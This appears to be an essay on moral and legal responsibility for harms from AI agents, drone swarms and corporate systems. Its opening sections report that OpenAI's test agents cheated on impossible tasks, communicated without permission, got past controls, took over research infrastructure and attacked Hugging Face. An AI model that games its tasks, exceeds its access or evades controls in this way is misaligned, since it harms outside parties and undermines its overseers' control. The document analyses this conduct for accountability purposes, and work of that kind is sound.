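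OpenAI saw several warning signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining unauthorised internet access. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents had improvised a message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, other staff found that agents had taken over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed its hacking tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

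Blame requires control and foresight. OpenAI had control because it could have stopped the tests. It may not have been able to foresee an attack on Hugging Face in particular, but by July its staff had seen agents in these tests communicate without permission and break into systems, so they could have imagined an attack on some outside company. ExploitGym's impossible tasks contributed to the attack, but OpenAI chose to run the agents with safeguards switched off. There is therefore little sign of a responsibility gap.

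It is harder to say which people at OpenAI were to blame. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for incidents didn't yet understand the significance of the message board in early July, although other staff knew about it. The company's knowledge was distributed among its employees, and whether the law treats a company as knowing what its employees know separately is a question of corporate liability. METR couldn't help with this, because its remit also excluded the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards.

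### Does calling them agents protect the company?

A year before the attack, Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, warned that companies could benefit from convincing the public that their models are agents, because blame for any harm might then fall on the models instead of the companies.

Their warning is part of a broader argument. Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is a status people give to one another, and sometimes to machines, and that this status is tied to being held to account. It can vary with the observer and the situation. AI researchers usually treat agency as a property that a system has to a greater or lesser degree. If Timaite and Castelle are right, a change to a model's network can't by itself make the model "more agentic", and researchers should study when people start treating a system as an agent that can answer for what it does.

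OpenAI's statements give the warning some support. The title of its July announcement, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026), doesn't mention that OpenAI's own models caused the incident. In August, OpenAI wrote that "OpenAI models circumvented controls", which is accurate but presents the models as the actors. A sentence about the staff who let the June run continue would draw the reader's attention to the staff instead.

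One reply is to use List's distinction between being an agent and being fit to be held responsible. Under that distinction, calling a machine an agent doesn't remove any responsibility from the people behind it. For example, a dog can chase a sheep intentionally, but its owner still has to pay the farmer.

Describing the models as agents can even make it easier to hold a company to account. METR's explanation depends on what the agents believed about the scorer and what they wanted from Hugging Face. It shows that impossible tasks encouraged cheating, and that agents given such tasks will look for help from others. OpenAI therefore can't easily claim that a similar attack in future was unforeseeable. A report that listed only technical faults would have made that claim easier.

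Timaite and Castelle could respond that the public doesn't separate agency from responsibility as carefully as List does. Strasser and Wilby have a similar worry about the intentional stance. An experiment could settle whether people blame OpenAI less when they read that its "agents" attacked Hugging Face. One group would read that description, and another would read about the same events described as a failed test by OpenAI.

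## Drone swarms and responsibility for an attack

Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face in OpenAI's tests, armed drones attack because somebody has ordered them to, but they may settle some of the details among themselves. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units were using software from the company Swarmer to coordinate small groups of drones, typically three. People choose the target area and authorise the strike, and the drones work out when each one drops its bombs. The newspaper's account relies on the company and on soldiers who use the software, so it is hard to check.

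These drones have much less to decide than the robots in TS-Swarm, which found a task order that nobody had given them, although the press calls such a group a swarm too. Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025) say in *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* that they know of no commercial deployment of a swarm in the stricter sense. They cite a forecast that armed forces will use swarms to gather information and support missions by 2030.

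Designs for single weapons that choose their own targets are older. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, describes a planned American missile that would search 33 square miles and identify and attack targets by itself. The manager of a US Army robot programme insisted to him that a human operator would approve any use of lethal force. Sparrow doubted this would last, because battles are getting faster and the operator may become a disadvantage.

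An operator also can't watch every member of a large group. Winfield and colleagues mention displays that summarise a swarm's state, such as heat maps of how reliable its information is. Someone who approves a strike from such a summary is approving a conclusion the drones have already reached.

### A strike on the wrong tanker

Suppose a commander orders three drones to destroy a military fuel tanker in an area that she has good reason to think civilians have left. The order is lawful. The drones may strike a vehicle only if the estimated probability that it is military is at least 95 per cent. All three detect the same tanker, but each estimates the probability at 75 per cent, so none would attack on its own data.

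The drones then combine their estimates. If military and civilian tankers are equally common, an estimate of 75 per cent means odds of 3 to 1. The drones treat their evidence as independent and multiply the odds, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, or about 96 per cent, so they strike. The tanker was carrying drinking water, and its civilian driver dies. The same patch of old army paint had misled all three drones, so their evidence should have counted only once, which would have left the probability at 75 per cent.

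The commander set the goal of the strike. She intended to destroy a military tanker, not to kill a civilian. Likewise, a doctor who orders a blood transfusion doesn't intend to give the patient the wrong blood, even if a laboratory's mistake causes her to do so.

The drones have no rival intention, since their only aim is the one the commander gave them. They add a false belief, at least in Dennett's sense, that the tanker is military. Unlike the valve robots, none of which held the group's judgment, every drone stores the figure of 96 per cent after the exchange, although none could have reached it alone. The strike therefore carries out the commander's intention, based on a mistake the drones made together.

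### The responsibility gap

Blame is harder to assign. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, credit Andreas Matthias (2004) with the term "responsibility gap". According to *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, such a gap can arise when people hand decisions to a machine that learns, because they give up some control and some knowledge, and even its programmers may not know what it will do. Considering everyone involved as a group doesn't help if the group lacks that knowledge too.

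Sparrow's example is an aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does so deliberately and for reasons of its own, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much or because it wants revenge for destroyed robots. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, summarises why Sparrow thinks we can't fairly blame anyone for the bombing:

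- The programmers can't fully predict or control what the aircraft does.
- The commander's orders don't fully determine what it does.
- The aircraft can't suffer, so punishing it would make no sense.

Sparrow thinks this matters because a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for each death. Otherwise we treat our enemies like vermin. The relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. The rule that soldiers must distinguish between legitimate and illegitimate targets also has little force if nobody can be responsible for breaking it. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

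The drones that hit the tanker are much simpler than Sparrow's aircraft, because they have no reasons of their own and only apply a formula. Sparrow says that weapons that merely act without immediate human control raise no new ethical questions, so he might not find a responsibility gap here. But *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* traces an older kind of gap to discussions of collective action. In these cases, several people each do something harmless, and the combination causes a harm that none of them could foresee. What happened to the driver is closer to this kind of case.

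### Coeckelbergh on networks and swarms

Coeckelbergh's complaint that robot ethics focuses on single machines comes from a 2011 article on military robots. He saw military thinking moving towards networks and swarms, in which many people and devices act together and no single part controls the whole. He thinks that if such systems became common, we would have to give up the idea that responsibility requires full control. Asking whether the human or the machine was responsible would no longer make sense. We would have to evaluate what the whole network does, and responsibility would be distributed among its human and non-human parts.

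He adds that nobody designs such a network as a whole. Many universities and companies write its software, often for civil purposes, which makes it hard to trace an attack back to an author. For example, the drones' formula for combining estimates could come from a free program that a student wrote for weather stations.

Coeckelbergh also wants ethicists to consider how weapons change the aims of the people who have them. Drones suit a policy of small pre-emptive raids, so having them can make that policy more attractive. Part of the blame for the driver's death might then belong to politicians who made such raids routine.

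The tanker case shows why it helps to look at the group. An inspector who tested each drone separately would find nothing wrong, because each one rightly held back at 75 per cent. The fault would appear only if the inspector showed all three the same misleading paint.

But this doesn't mean responsibility has to be spread over the whole network. Although nobody controlled every step, the commander decided whether to launch the drones, and whoever chose the formula could have asked whether the drones' evidence might come from a common source. Coeckelbergh accepts that one part of a network can have much more power than the others, and that a swarm can be under central control. He leaves open how people would hold one another responsible under his proposal.

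### Holding the supervisors responsible

Nyholm thinks that most alleged responsibility gaps disappear once we stop picturing robots as acting alone. He compares two children. One plays with her toys on her own initiative while a parent watches. The other rakes leaves because a parent told her to, and the parent makes sure she does it properly. The second child is collaborating with the parent, even though she does most of the work. A military robot is like the second child, since officers set its goals and engineers can change how it works.

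We would also blame the human partner, just as an adult who takes a child along to rob a bank is responsible even if the child holds the gun. Unpredictability doesn't change this, because a person who chooses to use a dangerous device that behaves randomly can still be responsible for the damage. Nyholm accepts that there would be real gaps in responsibility if people lost control of advanced robots, but he doesn't think we should judge the robots we can control by that possibility.

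For him, the difficult question is which people are most responsible. He suggests asking five questions about a military robot, which have different answers in the tanker case:

| Question | Answer in the tanker case |
|---|---|
| Who supervises it? | The commander and the operator |
| Who can start it, take over or stop it? | The operator, until the drones strike |
| Whose preferences does it follow? | The commander's about the target, the developers' about how to combine evidence |
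| Who is best placed to watch it? | The operator, who sees a figure of 96 per cent |
| Who understands broadly how it works? | The developers |

These answers help to assign blame once we know more. If the developers knew that one misleading sight could fool all the drones and told nobody, they are to blame. If they warned the commander and she ignored them, she bears most of the blame. The operator could have stopped the strike but had no reason to.

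However, some of the supervision Nyholm describes comes too late for the driver. In his examples, officers stop using a robot that performs badly and engineers update its software. This protects the next driver, but preventing this strike would have required someone with enough time and information to question the 96 per cent figure. Like Radanliev's argument about Talos, Nyholm's doesn't show that anyone in charge did something wrong.

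Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for what the robots do. This would settle who has to answer for an attack, much as List wants somebody to take on full responsibility for a machine that makes high-stakes decisions. But a person probably can't become blameworthy by agreeing to it. A man who guarantees his brother's loan may have to repay it, but he isn't the one who wasted the money. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, thinks the military chain of command already gives us a way to determine who is responsible.

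### Faultless responsibility

*Faultless responsibility* (Floridi, 2016) is about harms that result from actions that are harmless in themselves. If Alice means to cause one thing and Bob another, and their actions together cause a third, neither of them necessarily meant to cause the third. If we consider only what people intend, we will therefore find nobody responsible. Floridi suggests starting instead with whether those affected are worse off, and then working back to everyone who contributed.

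He takes the idea from the way programmers train neural networks. When the output is wrong, a procedure called back propagation works backwards through the network and adjusts the connections that contributed to the error. Floridi's version for society has five steps:

1. Identify the harmful result.
2. Identify the network of agents that caused it.
3. Treat every agent in that network as fully responsible by default, whatever it intended.
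4. Correct the result, for example through new rules or incentives.
5. Repeat this until the result is acceptable.

The third step resembles the strict liability that List suggests for owners and operators. An agent can escape responsibility by showing that it wasn't involved. The system works best if everyone knows about it in advance and knows that the others do too, because they then have a reason to restrain themselves and each other.

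Two Dutch court cases show how responsibility can be assigned within a group. Dutch law lets two cyclists ride side by side, but not three. In 1948, the Supreme Court ruled that when a third cyclist joins a pair, each of the three is fully responsible, because any of them can easily correct the situation. Another rule lets three boats moor side by side on a river. When a fourth boat joined them, the court held in 1931 that only the fourth was responsible, because the others could not easily have corrected the situation.

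Floridi's method assigns responsibility only to individual agents, not to the network itself. In the tanker case, it would make the commander, the operator and the developers all responsible by default. The drones could be responsible too, but only if they can learn and change their own rules. For such drones, back propagation could be more than a metaphor, because the correction might adjust the weight each drone gives to other drones' estimates.

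This gives developers a good reason to learn how their part of the system interacts with the rest. Floridi admits it may seem unfair to people who meant no harm. He replies that some of this unfairness is tragic and unavoidable, and that the purpose is to prevent harm, not to blame or punish. He also admits that people may become too cautious, like cyclists who refuse to ride even in pairs. Some extra caution would be welcome with armed drones, however.

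But warning everyone in advance is difficult. The student who wrote the program for weather stations doesn't know it is now part of a weapon, so the prospect of being held responsible can't make her more careful. The driver's family would also learn little from a list of everyone who contributed, because they want to know why he died as well as who was involved.

The boat case suggests a way to shorten the list. If the developers could easily have prevented the mistake and the operator could not, the developers should bear most of the responsibility. Floridi allows for such adjustments, but the more we adjust responsibility to what each person could have prevented, the closer we come to ordinary blame, which he wanted to supplement.

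### Holding the human-machine group responsible

Perhaps the commander, the operator and the drones are responsible as a group. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* reports a view that people and machines can form a "hybrid agent" that meets the conditions of moral agency, and that the machines then bear a share of the responsibility.

Hakli and Mäkelä argue that an engineered robot cannot be responsible for what it does, even if it has consciousness, emotions and the ability to criticise its own values. They grant it these capacities because roboticists can always promise to add a missing one to the next model. By their argument, Talos could not be blamed if Hephaestus made him. They use an account by Mele, who imagines two people with identical minds. One acquired her values authentically, while somebody manipulated the other into having hers, and Mele concludes that only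 the first is autonomous. Hakli and Mäkelä liken a robot to the second person, because its makers gave it its values.

They conclude that if robots can't be moral agents, the drones in a hybrid group of people and drones can't be even partly responsible for what the group does. They also doubt that a group made up entirely of people can be responsible in its own right, because its members give it a purpose, design its procedures and carry out its actions, and so remain in control of it. If this is right, we should look for the people who are responsible and ignore the group.

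Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, agrees about machines but makes an exception for groups of people. He compares design to covert manipulation. Suppose somebody secretly leaves a man no options except different ways of harming his neighbour. If the man picks one because he really wants to, he can still be responsible. But if somebody alters his mind so that he can't conceive of doing anything else, he isn't. Courtenage thinks a machine is in this second position, because its design determines what it wants as well as what it can do. Letting it choose at random or rewrite its own code doesn't make it responsible, since the design also determines how it does those things.

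A company also has a design, its founding documents and policies, but its members have free will that this design doesn't control. For example, a board can adopt environmental goals because its members have come to care about them. Courtenage concludes that the design only partly manipulates the company, so the company can be responsible.

This exception doesn't cover the drones, because Courtenage treats a machine's users and supervisors as associated with it but not as parts of it. The commander's free will therefore doesn't make her drones free. Her army unit could be responsible because it consists of people, but the drones would then be the unit's equipment.

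Hakli and Mäkelä agree with Courtenage that people in a group keep their own wills, but they draw the opposite conclusion from it. The difference would matter if several officers had each ignored a minor warning about the drones and none had done anything very wrong. Courtenage could blame the unit for procedures that let this happen. Hakli and Mäkelä would have to divide the blame among the officers, and the total might be small.

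The comparison with manipulation is questionable because a manipulator overrides values that a person already had, while an engineer who builds a robot has nothing to override. Courtenage himself allows that a machine with a very general design might be free enough to be responsible, but drones that apply a fixed formula to decide what to bomb are unlikely to be an example.

### Blaming nobody

Suppose the developers had tested the drones together, the commander had checked the area, and nobody had reason to expect old army paint on a water tanker. Then nobody is to blame for the driver's death. The same can be true when human soldiers make an honest mistake. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, but he objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible. He compares them to anti-personnel mines, whose users leave it to chance who dies.

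Sparrow has a strong case against using the drones if every failure has a new cause that nobody could have foreseen. But if they usually fail by counting the same evidence several times, an investigation of the first death could reveal this. Anyone who then launched the same drones without changing the formula would know about the danger and could be to blame for the next death.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* discusses the related objection that there would be nobody to punish. Nyholm reports John Danaher's worry about a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish somebody but can't find a suitable target. This could lead them to punish the operator just because she was closest to the strike. Courtenage thinks Sparrow is too quick to dismiss punishing machines, since we punish companies even though they can't suffer. But a fine affects a company because it wants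 to keep its money, and it is unclear what would affect a drone similarly.

### Command responsibility

The law of war can hold commanders responsible for crimes that they didn't commit or order. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty if she knew or should have known that her subordinates were committing crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The founding treaty of the International Criminal Court includes this rule.

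Command responsibility fits drones poorly because it assumes that a subordinate has committed a crime. Most war crimes require intent or knowledge, which a court would be unlikely to find in a drone. If a commander launches drones that she knows will mistake water tankers for military tankers, it is more natural to charge her for her own decision.

There may be no crime in the tanker case. Under the same treaty, attacking civilians is a war crime only if it is intentional, and the commander thought there were no civilians in the area. She still had a duty to do everything feasible to verify the target, and her country may owe compensation if it broke the law of war. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* cites a survey by the legal scholar Neha Jain of other doctrines that could help assign responsibility. The liability of the company that built the drones is a separate question.

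### Governing swarms before something goes wrong

Winfield and colleagues want to prevent accidents with civil swarms by overseeing them from the first idea until the robots are scrapped. They think swarms need special rules because of emergence, meaning behaviour that arises from the robots' interactions and that no single robot's program describes. Engineers want such behaviour in a swarm, although they would treat it as a fault in most machines.

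Their framework has six parts: consulting the people affected, assessing ethical risks, letting people monitor the swarm and intervene, recording data, investigating accidents, and reusing or recycling the robots. Designers have to consider the dangers of individual robots separately from those of the swarm, a step that might have exposed the drones' fault. A governance board would include independent experts and representatives of those affected, and could order changes. It would monitor a new swarm closely, relax its oversight if all went well, and tighten it again after a serious accident.

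One of their fictional examples is a fleet of 30 large drones that fight forest fires in California. They identify "lack of informed command" as a risk, meaning that it may be unclear who is in charge of the swarm. They recommend clear markings and announcements from the fire brigade, and they want a person to approve action against a fire because the fire might be a barbecue. They give a high rating to the risk that someone uses the drones for other purposes, such as warfare, and say that any such use would need its own assessment.

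Some of this would work for armed drones. With good records, investigators could see that the three estimates of 75 per cent all depended on the same paint, and could recommend a different formula. Consultation would be much harder, because the people most at risk often live on the enemy's side, and no army is likely to give them seats on its governance board.

International rules could protect them instead. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons, but have not agreed on a treaty for autonomous ones. The current group of government experts works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. It must draft elements of an instrument, which need not be legally binding, and report to a review conference in November 2026.

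A draft from 2025 describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of one or more weapons and other components that can select and attack a target without human intervention. Under this description, the three drones could count as a single system, even though none would have attacked alone. The draft also calls for human judgement and control appropriate to the context. In the tanker case, it is unclear whether an operator exercises such judgement if all she sees is a figure of 96 per cent.

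## How courts find the intention of companies and computer programs

Courts have been deciding what companies know and intend for over a century. A company is a legal person, so it can own a warehouse, sign a contract or commit a crime, and many crimes require knowledge or intention. Judges have to decide cases before philosophers settle whether a company is a group agent, so they use rules that specify whose state of mind counts as the company's, or what can substitute for a state of mind. They may need similar rules for groups of machines.

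### One person who is the company

In September 1969, a pensioner went to a Tesco supermarket in Northwich to buy washing powder. A poster in the window offered the giant size for 2s 11d, a shilling less than usual. But the reduced packets had run out the evening before, and an assistant had filled the shelf with ordinary ones without telling the manager, Mr Clement. That morning, Clement wrote "All special offers O.K." in his record book without checking the shelf. The pensioner had to pay full price, and an inspector prosecuted Tesco.

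Tesco had a defence if the offence was the fault of "another person" and the company itself had taken all reasonable precautions. In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords therefore had to decide whether Clement's carelessness was also the company's. It held that it was not, so Clement counted as another person. Tesco had also taken the required precautions by training him and sending an inspector to the shop every week.

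Lord Reid reasoned that a company has no mind or hands, so it has to act through people. Some of these people act *as* the company, and their minds are its mind. They are normally the directors and perhaps other senior officers, and anyone to whom the board has given full discretion to act independently. Clement had some discretion, but three levels of supervisors separated him from the board. Lord Reid also quoted an earlier judge who compared a company to a human body, with directors and managers as its brain and other employees as its hands.

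The person whose mind counts as the company's is known to lawyers as its "directing mind and will". This is the single-agent model applied to a company, and it resembles Mathews's connected robots, in which one unit decides for the whole body. The model favours large companies. A woman who runs her own shop is the directing mind of her business, so her carelessness always counts as the business's. Hansard (1971) records that an MP, Mr Fletcher-Cooke, complained about this in Parliament a few weeks after the judgment. He said nobody had expected a large firm to be able to escape liability by blaming one of its managers. Lord Reid's answer was that Clement was the counterpart of the small shopkeeper, and that prosecutors could charge him personally.

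The Privy Council loosened the test in 1995, in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission*. Two investment managers at Meridian, Koo and Ng, had joined a scheme to take control of a cash-rich New Zealand company and use its assets for their own purposes. They used money under Meridian's management to buy 49 per cent of the target company's shares. New Zealand law required anyone who knew they had such a large holding to disclose it immediately. Meridian disclosed nothing, and argued that its board had not known about the purchase.

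Lord Hoffmann asked what the disclosure law was for. If only the board's knowledge counted, a company could avoid disclosure by making sure that its directors paid as little attention as possible to its investment managers. He therefore held that Meridian knew what Koo knew. But he didn't extend this to every employee and every law. A lorry driver who kills someone by reckless driving doesn't make his employer guilty of manslaughter just because the employer authorised him to drive.

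According to a lecture published by Lincoln's Inn (2018), the Meridian judgment displaced the "canonical status" of the directing mind. The judgment also changed what courts look for, because Lord Hoffmann denied that there is such a thing as "the company as such", apart from the rules that determine whose acts count as the company's. The same employee's acts can therefore count as the company's under one law but not under another, and a court that attributes Koo's knowledge to Meridian is applying a rule rather than discovering a fact about Meridian's mind.

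The United Kingdom has since widened the test by statute. From 26 December 2023, a company was guilty of certain economic crimes, such as fraud, if a senior manager committed them while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. The law firm CMS reports in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* that section 250 of that Act extended the rule to every criminal offence from 29 June 2026. Hargreaves (2026) warns companies in *Section 250* that reasonable procedures for preventing crime are no defence under this rule.

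A person counts as a senior manager, whatever their title, if they play a significant role in decisions about the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or actually manage them. Clement ran one shop out of several hundred, so he probably wouldn't count, though a regional director might. The new rule still requires one guilty person, so it doesn't cover a company in which every manager knows too little to be guilty.

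### Adding up what employees know

American courts have tried to deal with such companies by adding up what their employees know. In the 1980s, banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. Between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough went to a branch of the Bank of New England 31 times. Each time, he handed a teller two to four cheques for less than $10,000 each and left with the total in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until it received a grand jury subpoena.

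In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of its employees' knowledge. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The bank objected that this would convict it merely for poor internal communication. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, approved the instruction and upheld the conviction. It reasoned that large companies divide knowledge among their employees, so a company can't claim innocence on the grounds that no individual had all the information.

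The usual objection is that adding up knowledge doesn't produce an intention. If one teller knows that the bank must report withdrawals above $10,000, another knows that several cheques can count as a single withdrawal, and they never discuss it, then the bank has both premises but nobody has drawn the conclusion. Nobody can decide to break a rule they haven't recognised. The tellers' two pieces of knowledge also don't jointly affect what the bank does, whereas the separate numbers in TS-Swarm jointly guide the robots.

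The First Circuit partly avoided this objection because it treated intention separately. To find that the bank had acted wilfully, the jury had to find either that an employee had wilfully failed to file a report or that the bank as an organisation had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties. There was evidence of both. A former teller testified that the head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report him because he was "a good customer". The bank had also circulated a memo about multiple transactions, and its staff suspected that McDonough was deliberately avoiding the rule.

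The case therefore supports aggregation less than the judge's instruction suggests, because on this evidence at least one employee knew everything that mattered. Yet the jury acquitted Murphy, the other head teller and McDonough, so it may have relied on the bank's indifference instead.

Later American courts have mostly refused to combine what several employees knew into a guilty state of mind for the company. *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010) concerned a contractor accused of making false claims for government money. The federal appeals court in Washington ordered a new trial on liability because it feared that the jury instruction on collective knowledge could have let jurors combine pieces of innocent knowledge and punish the company for a mere mistake. In *Southland v. INSpire* (2004), another appeals court held that securities fraud generally requires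 a guilty state of mind in the individual officials who made or approved a false statement. The English judge who tried the ferry company after the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster likewise refused to add up several people's faults, and the company was acquitted.

Aggregation is more plausible when a law requires only knowledge. For example, the OpenAI staff who had noticed different warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face might together give the company knowledge of all those signs, but that wouldn't show that the company intended the attack.

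### Reading intention from the way a company works

The Australian law professor Elise Bant looks for a company's intention in its systems, policies and practices rather than in anyone's state of mind. Under her model of "systems intentionality", set out in *Rethinking Corporate Groups* (2025), these both reveal and constitute what the company knows and intends.

Bant illustrates this with a cook who follows a cake recipe. The cook clearly means to bake a cake, whether she beats the eggs herself, uses a food processor or leaves the job to a carer who secretly hopes the cake will fail. If the cook says she is making a cake but makes pancakes, Bant thinks we should start by assuming that she meant to make pancakes. The cook can still show that it was a mistake, perhaps because the food processor broke down, but this is much harder to believe if she makes pancakes every week and never changes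 the recipe.

Bant argues that companies work in the same way. A system exists for a purpose, so a company that uses one acts deliberately and must know the features that make it work. Whether the company also intends a particular result depends on the details of the system, including the steps it leaves out and how the company responds when something goes wrong. It doesn't depend on whether an employee who carries out one step is paying attention.

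Bant's approach resembles Dennett's intentional stance in inferring intentions from patterns of behaviour. But she attributes the intentions to the company, not its software. She denies that code makes any decisions autonomously, and treats programs, like employees, as means by which a company acts.

Her model reached the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Productivity Partners ran a college whose students could pay for vocational courses with government loans. The college could claim the fees for anyone still enrolled on a certain date. It knew that some people were enrolling without realising it or were unsuitable for the course. To guard against this, staff phoned new students to check that they wanted to enrol, and the college withdrew students who had shown no sign of taking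 part. The college then removed both safeguards. According to Johnson Winter Slattery's *High Court on unconscionable conduct*, the case concerned about A$54 million in fees for such students.

The High Court dismissed the college's appeal and upheld the finding that it had acted unconscionably. Justice Gordon said that corporations "think" and act through systems, and she and Justice Edelman each concluded that the college had acted knowingly and intentionally. The judges also agreed that Mr Wills, the college's acting chief executive for part of the period, was knowingly concerned in its conduct.

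It is less clear how much of the court accepted the model. Soon after the judgment, Bant wrote in *The game is up for corporate fraudsters* (2024) that the High Court had found that companies think and act directly through their systems. In her later article, she says more cautiously that two of the seven judges separately used reasoning consistent with her model, and that two others "arguably" endorsed Gordon's analysis. Cheong's *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine* counts those two as supporters and argues that English courts are already moving in the same direction in cases about parent companies' duties. Because Wills knew about the changes, the decision doesn't test the model where it would matter most, in a company where nobody understood what its system was doing.

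Bant and Edelman also differ over which systems count. Edelman referred to systems built with the authority of the senior people who control a company. Bant thinks this could bring back the search for responsible individuals and let a company plead ignorance of a practice it had rewarded for years. Gordon accepted that a system can develop "organically as a practice". This matters for learning machines because they can develop a practice that nobody has approved.

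However, a persistent bad result doesn't always show that a company wants it. A hospital that loses letters every week may just be badly run. The case against the college was stronger because the college removed safeguards that had been working and gained money as a result. Bant would also require the company to prove that it made a mistake, which is hard to reconcile with ordinary criminal law. In the Tesco case, Lord Reid called it an invariable rule that the prosecution must prove a guilty mind where an offence requires one. *Productivity Partners* was a civil case, so the court did not have to resolve this conflict.

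### A trading program and the man who wrote it

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered contracts made by computer programs that no one knew about at the time. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automatic program. One day in April 2017, a mistake by Quoine cut its quoting program off from outside prices, so most offers disappeared from the exchange. Quoine's software then treated some customers' loans as unsafe and bought the cryptocurrency ether on their behalf at the best price available.

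The best price came from B2C2's program. Its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set it to offer ether at 10 bitcoins each whenever it lacked enough market data. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoins, so B2C2 sold its ether for about 250 times what it was worth. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine argued that its customers had bought by mistake. This argument could succeed under the law of mistake only if B2C2 had known about the mistake or, in some circumstances, should have known. The programs couldn't know anything. The trial judge compared them to a kitchen blender and left open how he would treat a program with "a mind of its own".

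Most of the appeal judges reasoned that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so they looked at what its programmer, Boonen, had known and intended from the time he wrote it until the trades took place. Quoine would have had to show that Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the price, and that he meant to take advantage of this. But the judges accepted that he had set the price to protect B2C2 when data was missing. They also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the contracts, and ruled against Quoine.

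Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing these trades, and he believed the trader would immediately have recognised a serious error. He and the majority differed partly over timing, since the majority considered what Boonen had in mind when the trades were only a remote possibility, while Mance imagined somebody watching them happen.

The majority's test is easier to apply to a real person, but it can let a programmer benefit from not thinking about unusual cases. Lord Hoffmann worried about a similar incentive for Meridian's directors. Considering what the programmer should have known reduces the problem, but not when the danger was hard to foresee.

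### Several programs that learn

Boonen's state of mind was useful evidence because he had chosen the price himself, but the maker of a learning program may never see the rule it learns.

Intention is harder to find when several makers are involved. For example, two rival petrol stations might buy pricing programs from different companies. Each program learns that the other matches every price cut within minutes, so cutting prices isn't profitable, and both gradually charge more. Neither maker planned this, and the programs never exchanged messages. Asking what each programmer intended gives a clear answer about each program, but it doesn't explain the high prices, which result from how the programs respond to each other.

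A court could ask what the makers and the station owners learned later. *Quoine* allows this to some extent, since the relevant period lasts until the contract is formed. An owner who sees why prices are rising and leaves the program running has made a decision that a court can assess. Or the court could follow Mance and ask what a reasonable person would have noticed. Combining the two makers' knowledge would go further than the Bank of New England case did, because the makers don't work for the same company.

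### One robot team and three companies

In an imaginary warehouse, one company's robots unload lorries and another's stack the shelves. A third company supplies a learning program that schedules both. The program learns that the robots work faster if they leave pallets in a certain corridor overnight, but the corridor leads to a fire exit. A technician at the unloading company knows where the pallets are, a technician at the stacking company knows where the corridor leads, and an engineer at the software company knows that the program will repeat any arrangement that saves time. Local law makes it a crime for a company to knowingly block a fire exit.

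Under the directing-mind approach, no company is guilty, because none of these three people is senior enough and nobody above them knows anything. The British senior manager rule gives the same result.

Aggregation doesn't help the prosecution either. The instruction in the Bank of New England case covered employees of one bank, and here each company has only one piece of the information. But if a single company employed all three people, it would count as knowing the exit was blocked, even though the people and robots did the same things. A business could therefore reduce its risk of conviction by dividing its work among several companies.

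The programmer's state of mind matters if the engineers at the software company told the program to use the corridor. In this case, they only told it to save time. They may have been careless not to penalise blocked exits, but they didn't know about this one.

Bant's approach suits the warehouse best because she developed it partly for groups and networks of companies. She thinks several companies can form one coordinated system while each remains a separate legal person. A court would then ask which of them had adopted the system, for example by authorising it or by joining a common enterprise. In a corporate group, the parent company has typically done so, but these three companies have no parent.

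For the first few nights, all three companies could plausibly say that the blocked exit was a mistake. Then a security guard complains to the unloading company, which thanks him and changes nothing. Bant would count this response as evidence of what the company is willing to accept. The other two companies haven't heard about the complaint, so they have a better defence. Bant would also examine the program's default settings, since she regards omitted steps as evidence of a company's choices. But the engineers could have included any of thousands of penalties, so leaving one out is weak evidence of their company's choices until somebody has given the company a reason to think about fire exits.

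Under the systems approach, therefore, all three companies are probably innocent of the crime at first, and one of them probably becomes guilty after the complaint. This seems right for a crime that requires knowledge. If a fire on the first night injures the guard, he can still claim compensation by showing carelessness or a defective product, without proving that anyone knew.

### Electronic persons

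The guard would have an easier time if he could sue the robot team itself. In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots "in the long run". Under this status, at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they cause. The resolution also listed other options, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

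In 2018, more than 150 specialists in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against making robots "electronic persons". They thought the idea overestimated what robots could do and would let manufacturers avoid responsibility. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had made a similar argument in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). They warned that people could use an electronic person to shield themselves from liability, and that it might have no money to compensate its victims.

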